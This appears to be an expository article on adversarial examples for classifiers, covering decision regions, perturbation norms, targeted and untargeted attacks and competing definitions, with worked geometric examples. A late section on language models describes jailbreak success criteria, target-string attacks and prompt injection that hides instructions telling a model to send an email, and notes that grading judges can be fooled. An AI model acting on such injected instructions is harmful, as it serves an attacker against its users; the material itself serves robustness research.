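# Untargeted and targeted adversarial examples: their regions, decision boundaries and minimum-norm definitions

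## Classifiers, decision regions and perturbations

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. The input may be a photograph, a recording, an email or a computer file, and the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and an attack moves an input out of the region where it started. We can then define, compare and sometimes compute the distances from the input to the nearest region with a wrong label and to the region of a chosen label.

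Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters. In 2004, researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable, as Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended the idea to non-linear classifiers and used it to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep image-recognition networks while trying to interpret them, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples".

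### How a classifier divides up its inputs

A classifier receives its input x as a list of numbers. In a grey-scale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or one point in a 784-dimensional space. The classifier computes a score Z_k(x) for every class k and outputs the class with the highest score, which is the predicted label. Machine-learning papers usually call these scores logits. The letter Z follows *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016).

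Most neural networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The number for class k is e^(Z_k) divided by the sum of e^(Z_j) over all classes j, and users commonly read it as the probability of class k. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the predicted label.

The decision region of label k, written R_k, is the set of inputs that the classifier labels k, whether or not that label is correct. In an image network, the region for "panda" contains every array of pixels that the network labels "panda", and most of those arrays need not look like an animal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, used this property when they perturbed images of random noise until a network gave them the same label as a real photograph.

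### A three-class example

A small case makes the regions easy to see. Let the input be a pair of numbers, x = (x1, x2), and let there be three classes, A, B and C, with these scores:

- Z_A(x) = 0
- Z_B(x) = 2·x1 − 1
- Z_C(x) = x1 + x2 − 2

At the point (0, 0) the scores are 0 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C, so the predicted label is A. Softmax would turn these scores into probabilities of roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. Fixing A's score at 0 everywhere loses no generality, because the label depends only on the differences between scores, and subtracting one class's score from all of them leaves those differences unchanged.

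Comparing the scores in pairs gives the regions. B scores higher than A where x1 > 0.5. C scores higher than A where x1 + x2 > 2, and higher than B where x2 > x1 + 1. The three lines where two scores are equal meet at (0.5, 1.5), where every score is 0. From that point, the border between A on the left and B on the right runs straight down, the border between A and C runs up and to the left, and the border between C and B runs up and to the right. The region of C is therefore a right-angled wedge that opens upwards. The starting point (0, 0) is in the region of A.

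Where two regions meet, the two highest scores are equal. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where the top score is tied. Conventions differ on which label a classifier outputs there. Lei and colleagues pick one of the tied labels at random, while the two-class malware detectors of Biggio and colleagues label a tie as malicious. In the three-class example, the choice affects only points on lines, which have no area.

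Some papers use "decision boundary" for a larger set. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines the boundary between two classes as all points where their scores are equal, and describes the classifier as "confused" there. But a third class can score higher at such a point. At (0.5, 3) in the example, A and B both score 0 and C scores 1.5, so the classifier clearly chooses C. The set of points where two classes have equal scores is better called their pairwise surface, and only part of it may belong to the decision boundary.

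The decision regions of a real network are more complicated than three wedges, but in the common rectifier (ReLU) network they are still made of flat-sided pieces. Each internal unit in such a network outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is therefore linear on each of many polyhedral pieces of the input space, and within each piece, comparing two scores gives a linear inequality, as in the example. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, concludes that each decision region is a union of polyhedra. A region can have several separate parts, even in a network with only two layers.

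Fawzi and colleagues tested whether trained networks produce scattered regions, using CaffeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. In each of three set-ups, they took 1,000 pairs of images with the same label and searched for a path between the two images along which the label never changed. They found one for every pair. The regions were not convex. A random mixture of two images from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, and a mixture of five or more usually left it. The search covered only a sample of image pairs and of points along each path, so it is good evidence that each label has one large connected region, but it cannot rule out small detached pockets.

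### Perturbations and valid inputs

A perturbation δ is the list of changes an attacker adds, number by number, to an input x. The altered input is x' = x + δ.

Some sums x + δ are not possible inputs. An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues imposed this range on their altered images in 2013, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The limit applies to x + δ, not to δ alone, so a pixel at 0.9 can fall by up to 0.9 but rise by only 0.1.

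Other applications limit perturbations in their own ways. Biggio and colleagues described each PDF file by how often certain keywords occur in it. Inserting new objects into a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so they only allowed the counts to increase. For images, Biggio and Roli point out that each pixel can have its own lower and upper bound. Setting both bounds to the pixel's original value keeps it fixed, which is useful when an attacker can alter an object but not the background.

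The three-class example has no such limits, so x1 and x2 may be any real numbers. If they were pixel values between 0 and 1, no attack could produce label C, because x1 + x2 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), where the classifier outputs B. A valid range can therefore make a label unreachable even when the classifier assigns that label to a region outside the range.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

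To call a perturbation small, one needs a measure of size. The usual choices are norms of the form ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), in which δ_i is the change to the i-th number. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 and L2 norms, and letting p grow without limit gives L∞. The L0 "norm" is a plain count of the numbers that change. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double the count.)

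Adding the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) to the four-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 1.0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0), which is a valid image. Two pixels change, so the L0 norm of δ is 2. The L1 norm is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ norm is the size of the larger change, 0.4. The table compares these values with the norms of two perturbations of a 784-pixel image.

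| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | All 784 pixels change by 0.1 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many entries change | 2 | 784 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 78.4 | 1 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last two columns show that the choice of norm determines which change counts as smaller. By the L∞ norm, a faint change to the whole image is ten times smaller than turning one black pixel white. By the other three norms it is larger, and by L0 it is 784 times larger. An attacker who keeps the L2 or L∞ norm low tends to spread slight changes over the whole picture, which Biggio and Roli liken to blurring. Keeping the L1 norm low favours strong changes to a few pixels, an effect like salt-and-pepper noise. Colour images need a further convention because each pixel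 has three numbers. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once in the L0 norm if any of its three colours changes.

Most work uses L2 or L∞, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. But a model that withstands faint changes everywhere may be much weaker against strong changes in a few places, and Scionis and colleagues criticize current benchmarks for not testing this. None of the four norms matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and use norms as a reasonable approximation. In other fields a norm can have a concrete meaning. When the features are keyword counts that can only rise, the L1 norm of a perturbation is the number of keywords the attacker adds to the PDF, and Biggio and colleagues found that five to ten were almost always enough to defeat a linear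 detector.

The L∞ norm also gives the simplest explanation of how a tiny perturbation can change a label. Suppose a score is linear, with each of n inputs multiplied by a weight, and let m be the average absolute value of the weights. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε (the budget) can raise the score by ε·m·n by changing every input by exactly ε in the direction that increases it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the L∞ norm of this perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect on the score grows with n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score rises by about 0.8 for a 784-pixel digit and by about 150 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. This comparison assumes that the weights are no smaller on average in the larger model, and real networks are only piecewise linear.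 The argument therefore explains why small perturbations can be effective, but it doesn't predict how small they will be.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

The source class, y, is the label from which an attack starts. An untargeted attack (sometimes called "non-targeted") succeeds if the predicted label is anything other than y. A targeted attack fixes a target class t in advance and succeeds only if the predicted label is t. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) make the same distinction. Biggio and Roli prefer "error-generic" and "error-specific", because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or inputs.

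The standard example of an untargeted attack uses an image of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel value by 0.007 in whichever direction increased the network's error on the true label. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that the label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The calculation pushed the image away from "panda" without any term that referred to "gibbon".

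The best-known pictures of a targeted attack come from Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for a small perturbation that would produce a label they chose. They altered correctly classified photographs of different things, and the network AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. Elsewhere in the paper, they measure distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

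In the three-class example, an attack that starts at (0, 0) has source class A. Moving to (1, 0) gives scores of 0, 1 and −1, so the label becomes B. An untargeted attack succeeds there, but a targeted attack with target C fails. Moving to (0, 3) gives scores of 0, −1 and 1, so the label becomes C and both attacks succeed. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label. For a malicious file that a detector has caught, that label is "legitimate", so Biggio and colleagues did not need to say which kind of attack theirs was.

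## Changed from which label: three definitions of an adversarial example

An attack starts from a source class y, which can be either the label the classifier gives the original input or the correct label. These differ when the classifier gets the original input wrong. The correct label can also change during the attack, if the perturbation turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. The same altered input may therefore be an adversarial example under one definition but not another.

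Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives input x, and c(x) the true label. Each definition compares f(x'), the prediction on the altered input, with a different label:

- Prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x). The classifier gives the altered input a different label from the original.
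- Corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x). The prediction on the altered input differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: f(x') ≠ c(x'). The prediction is wrong for the altered input itself.

The prediction-change definition, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, doesn't refer to the true label, so anyone who can run the classifier can check it. The corrupted-instance definition treats x' as a damaged copy of x, so the classifier should still give it the true label of x. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x'. It is also the hardest to check, because x' is a new input and someone has to supply its true label.

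All of these definitions are still in use. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which an input with label ℓ has an adversarial example if some point within distance ε gets a label other than ℓ. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, compare the prediction with the true label of the altered input, as in the error-region definition. Their definition does not require an original input, and they call an example "grounded" if the attacker built it from a harmless one. An image made from scratch can therefore be adversarial in their sense, but it has no perturbation to measure.

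### A one-dimensional case

Suppose each input is a single number whose true label is A below 0 and B from 0 up. The classifier's threshold is slightly too high, so it outputs A below 0.2 and B from 0.2 up. Its error region is the interval from 0 up to (but not including) 0.2, where it outputs A but the true label is B.

At x = −0.1 the classifier correctly outputs A. To change the prediction, an attacker must reach 0.2, a distance of 0.3. The corrupted-instance distance is also 0.3, because the original prediction was correct. The error region begins at 0, a distance of 0.1, where the true label becomes B but the classifier still outputs A. This point is therefore an adversarial example under the error-region definition, even though the prediction hasn't changed. At 0.2 the attack succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, although the true label there is B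 and the classifier is correct.

At x = 0.1 the classifier is already wrong without any attack, so the corrupted-instance and error-region distances are both 0. The prediction-change distance is 0.1, and moving the input that far corrects the classifier's mistake.

The definitions agree when the starting point is x = 0.3, which the classifier correctly labels B. Just below 0.2, the prediction switches to A while the true label is still B. People usually mean this kind of case when they talk about adversarial examples.

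| Starting point | Prediction | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | A | A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | A | B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | B | B | just over 0.1 | just over 0.1 | just over 0.1 |
| −0.1, perfect classifier | A | A | 0.1 | 0.1 | no example |

In the last row, the classifier's threshold is 0, so it classifies every point correctly. No error-region example can exist, and Diochnos and colleagues assign such a classifier infinite robustness. The other two definitions still give a distance of 0.1, the distance from x to the point where the true label changes, so a perfect classifier can look fragile under them.

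Suggala and colleagues, whose work Diochnos and colleagues discuss, use a stricter definition that combines the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions. It requires the prediction on x' to differ from the true labels of both x and x'. From 0.3 this changes nothing. From −0.1 it leaves no adversarial example at any distance, because the prediction is A everywhere below 0.2 and correct from 0.2 on.

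The gap between the definitions can be much larger than in this example. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits, with rules that output 1 only if every bit in a chosen set is 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 2 bits, and the classifier depends on those 2 and 18 irrelevant ones. The classifier nearly always outputs 0. An attacker can change its output only by setting all 20 bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips on average, since about half are already 1. The attacker can reach the error region by setting just the 2 relevant bits to 1, which takes one flip on average, because the true label is then 1 and the classifier almost certainly still outputs 0. The classifier is therefore about ten times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition.

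They proved that if the classifier's rule has h bits, the average prediction-change distance is h/2 + 2^(−h). If the shorter of the classifier's rule and the true rule has m bits, the average error-region distance lies between m/16 and m + 1, unless the two rules are identical. Find-S, a standard learning algorithm, produces oversized rules for many true rules, so they are not a contrived case.

### Targeted versions

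All three definitions require a targeted attack from class i to class j to produce the prediction f(x') = j. They differ in which label must be i. For prediction change, it is the label the classifier gave the original input, f(x) = i. For a corrupted instance, it is the original's true label, c(x) = i. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state this version and use it to define a targeted adversarial risk. For an error-region example, it is the true label of the altered input, c(x') = i.

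The error-region version requires x' itself to be an input of class i that the classifier labels j. An attack does not alter the classifier, so the classifier must already make that mistake before the attack. If it labels no input of class i as j, no adversarial example from i to j exists, however large the attacker's budget. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the set of inputs that belong to i and get label j must therefore not be empty. They expect large real classifiers to meet this condition, but nothing guarantees it for every pair of classes. One input of class i labeled j is enough to meet it, even if that input is not in the test set.

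The one-dimensional classifier labels some B inputs as A, so it meets the condition for a targeted error-region attack from B to A. It never labels an A input as B, so a targeted attack from A to B is impossible under the error-region definition, even though the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both allow one from −0.1 at a distance of 0.3.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum give a looser targeted definition, in which the true label of x' may be anything except the target class j. The classifier only has to mistake x' for class j, whichever other class x' belongs to.

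Under the corrupted-instance definition, an attack succeeds with no perturbation if the classifier already labels an input of class i as j. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this when they measured targeted attacks by attacking only images that did not belong to the target class and that the classifier had not already assigned to it.

### When the definitions agree

The three definitions coincide under two assumptions. If the classifier labels the original input correctly, then f(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree. If the perturbation is too small to change the true label, then c(x') = c(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. Diochnos and colleagues call these assumptions "initial correctness" and "truth proximity". Both usually hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues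 treat the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

Researchers can ensure that the classifier is correct before the attack by leaving out the inputs it misclassifies, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do when they compute how often an attack succeeds. The source class y is then both the predicted and the true label of x.

Truth proximity is harder to check because it is a claim about every point within the budget, and nobody can label them all. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes the budget as a way round this problem. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label of a clean image to every point within ε of it. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, even if the change to the image is visible.

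Whether the true label stays the same within a perturbation budget depends on the norm. Goodfellow compared images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. By the L2 norm, the closest two images of different digits were a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise with an L2 norm of 4.8 left another 4 still recognizable as a 4, so an L2 budget large enough to include that noise could also include a different digit. By the L∞ norm, the closest pair was 0.76 apart and the noise measured only 0.3, which suggests that 0.3 is a safe L∞ budget for digits. However, the comparison only covered images in the collection, and an attacker can make new ones.

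### Changed images with unchanged predictions

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested truth proximity by looking for counterexamples, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. In these, the true label changes but the prediction does not, as in the move from −0.1 to 0 in the one-dimensional case. They count as adversarial under the error-region definition but not under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definitions.

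The formal definition in the 2020 paper has three conditions: f(x') = f(x); c(x') differs from c(x) and is a real class; and the perturbation is no larger than ε. Most arrays of pixels show nothing recognizable, and Tramèr and colleagues put those in a separate "garbage" class. Requiring a real class therefore means that smearing a digit beyond recognition does not count. Without the limit on size, an attacker could start from an 8 and present any ordinary digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

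A classifier that gives every input the same label shows why this failure needs its own name. It is useless, but it is perfectly robust by that definition because no perturbation changes its prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a less obvious case, in which a classifier must tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier ignores 10 of the coordinates and still scores nearly 100% on test points. But an attacker can move any point on the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's output the same.

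The main experiment used MNIST. For each test image, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training images of other digits, then found the one closest to the test image. It altered the test image towards that neighbour, within a limit on the size of the change. For the L0 norm, it also discarded changes that did not help to make the new digit, and successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. For the 2020 paper, one of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor.

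| Budget | Altered by | Images to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | program | 55% |
| L∞, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The counts depend somewhat on how much agreement is required. When Jacobsen and colleagues required at least 70% of the people to choose the same new digit, the first two rows fell to 48 and 14 images out of 100. Even at that threshold, truth proximity fails for many digits at budgets that researchers had treated as safe.

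The effect on measured robustness is large. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier whose designers had proved that it gives at least 87% of test images their original label under any L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it is about corrupted instances, so it concerns whether the prediction matches c(x), while the people were reporting c(x'), which had changed.

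Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers built to resist perturbations did worse on these images than an undefended network. Among program-made images at 0.4 that people had relabelled, the undefended network agreed with the people on 51%, while Binary-ABS, a defended classifier, agreed on 8%. This makes sense because robust training teaches a classifier that every point within ε has the original's label, including points where that is false. But the comparison uses only a few dozen images of digits, and the evidence is weaker at 0.3, because in the 2019 paper the undefended network got none of the relabelled images right either.

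A measure of distance that avoided the problem would have to put, for any input, every input of the same class closer than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could always classify a new input correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Later work also finds the trade-off but suggests it is less severe than it first looked. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small MNIST network. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 80.0% of the handmade invariance-based images and none of the images with ordinary adversarial perturbations (L∞, 0.3). Training on the perturbed images raised accuracy on them to 88.9% but lowered accuracy on the invariance-based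 images to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave a better balance than either method, with 71.0% on the invariance-based images and 79.0% on the perturbed ones.

Rauter and colleagues also found that Tramèr and colleagues' program often attaches the wrong label to the images it makes, so they asked ten people to relabel 500 of them. Further training with the program's labels cut the ordinary network's accuracy on clean digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, while training with the human labels cut it only to 95.0%. Their tests used only 100 images of each kind, but they show how much an error-region measurement depends on who supplies the true labels.

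Truth proximity can also fail in the opposite way, when the prediction and the true label both change. In the one-dimensional case, moving from 0.3 to −0.1 changes both the predicted and the true label from B to A. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, although the classifier is right at both points.

Attacks within a commonly used budget can also change photographs so much that they no longer fit their original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Their best network kept the original label on 74% of attacked images. They then showed people images on which the network had failed. From this small study, they estimate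 that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would also score only about 90%. A sizeable part of the network's apparent failures may therefore be on images whose original label is no longer correct.

Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist perturbations, and earlier work they cite found that images made to attack such networks fool people more easily. Truth proximity is a safer assumption for undefended networks, which usually misclassify images after much smaller changes, such as the 0.007 per pixel that changed the label from panda to gibbon.

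### Neither small nor successful

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while co-writing the 2013 paper, now prefers to define them much more broadly, as any inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They need not be slightly altered copies of other inputs. He gives the example of a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose to confuse a vision system. The system tagged the photograph only as "material".

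Goodfellow judges a mistake against correct behaviour rather than human perception. People may be the best available guide to what a photograph shows, but they also fall for optical illusions, and he would like systems to be harder to fool than people are. His definition is therefore close to the error-region one.

Unlike the definitions above, his does not require the attack to work. He argues that if an input had to fool the model to count as an adversarial example, every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples, which would make the figure uninformative. Fenaux and Kerschbaum do require the attack to succeed.

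Goodfellow's definition suits security work, where an attacker may send whatever input is convenient, but it doesn't help with geometry. Under this definition, whether an input is adversarial depends on why someone made it. One of two identical images could therefore be adversarial and the other not, so no region of the input space contains exactly the adversarial inputs. To discuss regions and distances, we have to define an adversarial example using only the labels at x and x'.

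### Outputs that are not labels

A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list, so it is easy to see whether the answer has changed. This is harder with a language model, because two replies can differ in every word and still mean the same thing. Almost any edit to a prompt changes the reply in some way, so a test for any change in the text would count nearly every edit as a success.

Attackers usually want a language model to produce a reply that its developer has tried to prevent, such as harmful instructions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition. A person or another model therefore has to read the reply and judge whether the attack succeeded.

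With a judge, the earlier definitions partly apply again. The language model and the judge together act as a classifier with two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and the inputs that lead to "harmful" form a region. The original input matters less than it does for images. Whether "dog" is a mistake depends on the picture, but Rando and colleagues note that a harmful reply should never appear, whatever the prompt. The region depends on the judge as well as the language model, because a different judge would count different inputs as successes.

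The judges in use have known faults. Early studies only searched replies for certain phrases. Most now use another language model to grade replies, and many of these set-ups count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. If a defence filters replies much as the judge grades them, it can score almost perfectly and still let through whatever the judge misses. Human judges don't fully solve these problems, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Even a perfect judge of harm would leave some odd cases, such as a user who asks the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied.

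Some researchers avoid the judge by specifying the words they want, such as a reply that begins "Sure, I can help you with that". Anyone can check for that string, but a reply may open with it and then say nothing useful. The definition is more reliable when the attacker wants an action. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, perhaps telling it to send an email. Rando and colleagues accept whether the email is sent as a direct measure of success.

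## The region and boundary for any wrong label

An untargeted attack succeeds wherever the classifier outputs a label other than the source class y. The untargeted adversarial region is therefore the complement of R_y, which is the union of all the other decision regions because each input gets exactly one label. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) define it the same way in *GuidedRay*, as all points whose label differs from that of the original input.

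In the three-class example, an untargeted attack on class A succeeds anywhere to the right of the line x1 = 0.5 or above the line x1 + x2 = 2. The region of A is convex, so the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The untargeted region is not convex, because (1, −2) has label B and (−3, 6) has label C, but their midpoint (−1, 2) has label A.

### The margin function

To check whether an attack has succeeded, we can compare the score of y with the highest score among the other classes:

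margin(x') = Z_y(x') − max over k ≠ y of Z_k(x')

The margin is positive where y has the highest score, zero where y ties for the highest score, and negative where another class scores higher, which means the attack has succeeded. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses this function and calls the set where it equals zero the decision boundary for class y. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reverses the sign, so a positive value there means the attack has succeeded.

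For class A in the example, the margin is the smaller of 1 − 2·x1 and 2 − x1 − x2. It is 1 at the starting point (0, 0), zero at (0.5, 0) and −1 at (1, 0).

### The pieces of the boundary

At a point where the margin is zero, y ties with at least one other class and no class scores higher. The boundary of R_y therefore consists of pieces, one for each class whose region borders R_y. The boundary of class A's region has two pieces, one shared with B and one with C. Each is a half-line, and they meet at (0.5, 1.5).

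Some papers include the whole of each pairwise surface in the boundary. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines the boundary for an untargeted attack on a class as the union of the surfaces between that class and each other class.

This set is too large. In the example, it consists of the full lines x1 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 2. The upper half of the first line lies inside the region of C. The lower half of the second line lies inside the region of B: at (2, 0), A and C both score 0, but B scores 3. Crossing either of these halves does not change the label at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, draw this difference in a diagram, with solid lines for the whole pairwise surfaces and a dotted outline for the true boundary. (DeepFool is an iterative algorithm that searches for a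 small perturbation by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear.)

A pairwise surface can also lie entirely outside the true boundary. Suppose the example had a fourth class, D, with score 3·x1 − 4. D scores higher than B only where x1 is above 3, so its region lies beyond B's and never touches A's. A and D tie on the line x1 = 4/3, but B or C scores higher than both everywhere on that line. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) allow for such classes by limiting how sharply the boundary may curve only for classes whose pairwise surfaces with the source class are close enough to the input.

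For real images, the nearby pieces can belong to several classes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for close boundary points in 50 mutually perpendicular directions from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. They accepted any wrong label and recorded which ones they found. Networks trained on adversarial examples usually had a greater variety of wrong labels near an image than ordinarily trained ones. The labels were also more evenly spread for every source class except bird and ship.

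### Why pairwise surfaces give the right distance

The extra parts of the pairwise surfaces make no difference to the distance from x to the boundary, as long as the scores are continuous, meaning that they never jump. To prove this, take a starting point x with a positive margin and define three sets:

- E is the true boundary, where the margin is exactly zero.
- S is the union of the pairwise surfaces between y and every other class.
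- N is the set of all points where the margin is zero or negative.

E lies inside S. Where the margin is zero, the highest-scoring other class has the same score as y, so the point is on the pairwise surface for that class.

S lies inside N because, on any pairwise surface, some other class scores as high as y, so the margin cannot be positive. A third class that scores higher than both only lowers the margin.

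No point of N is closer to x than the nearest point of E. On the straight line from x to any point of N, the margin starts positive and ends at zero or below. The margin is continuous, so it equals zero at some point on that line. That point belongs to E and is no further from x than the point of N is.

So nothing in S can be closer to x than the nearest point of E, and that point is itself in S. All three sets are the same distance from x. The nearest point of S must also be on the true boundary, because if its margin were negative, the line from x to it would cross E at a closer point that also belongs to S.

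The proof works for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. It also works when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, because every point on a straight line between two valid images is also valid. Croce and Hein (2020) use the continuity argument in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Once their attack has found a point with a wrong label, a closer tie must lie on the line back to the original input, so they search that line for it.

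The proof assumes that the attacker accepts any wrong label. The nearest point to (0, 0) on the surface between A and C is (1, 1), where the classifier outputs B, so using the nearest point on that surface can mislead an attacker who wants C.

### A formula for linear scores

The distance has an exact formula when the scores are affine, meaning that each is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, Z_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, as in the three-class example. The points where y scores at least as high as a given class k then form a half-space, with the pairwise surface as its flat boundary. R_y is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron.

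An input leaves the polyhedron once the score of any other class reaches that of y. We can therefore find the smallest perturbation for each of the other classes separately and take the smallest of these. Fawzi and colleagues define the overall minimum the same way in their 2016 paper.

For class k, let g = Z_y(x) − Z_k(x) be the gap between the two scores at the start, and let v = w_k − w_y be the difference between their weights. A perturbation δ reduces the gap by v·δ, so class k catches up when v·δ is at least g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, v·δ is at most ‖v‖₂·‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as v. The smallest perturbation is therefore δ = g·v/‖v‖₂², and its L2 norm is g/‖v‖₂. Taking the minimum over all the other classes gives

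d_u(x) = min over k ≠ y of (Z_y(x) − Z_k(x)) / ‖w_y − w_k‖₂

A class with the same weights as y never catches up, so the minimum leaves it out.

For other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. If the Lp norm measures the perturbation, the formula divides by the dual norm of the weight difference, which is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) confirm in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that this distance is exact for linear classifiers.

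The dual norm reflects how the attacker can best distribute the perturbation across the inputs. Under L∞, the best attack changes every input, so every weight difference contributes, whereas under L1 it changes only the input with the largest weight difference.

In the example, the gap from A to B at (0, 0) is 1 and the weight difference is (2, 0). The gap from A to C is 2 and the weight difference is (1, 1).

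| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm | Distance to surface with B | Distance to surface with C | d_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L∞ | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/1 = 2 | 0.5 |
| L2 | L2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/√2 = 1.414 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | L1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.5 |

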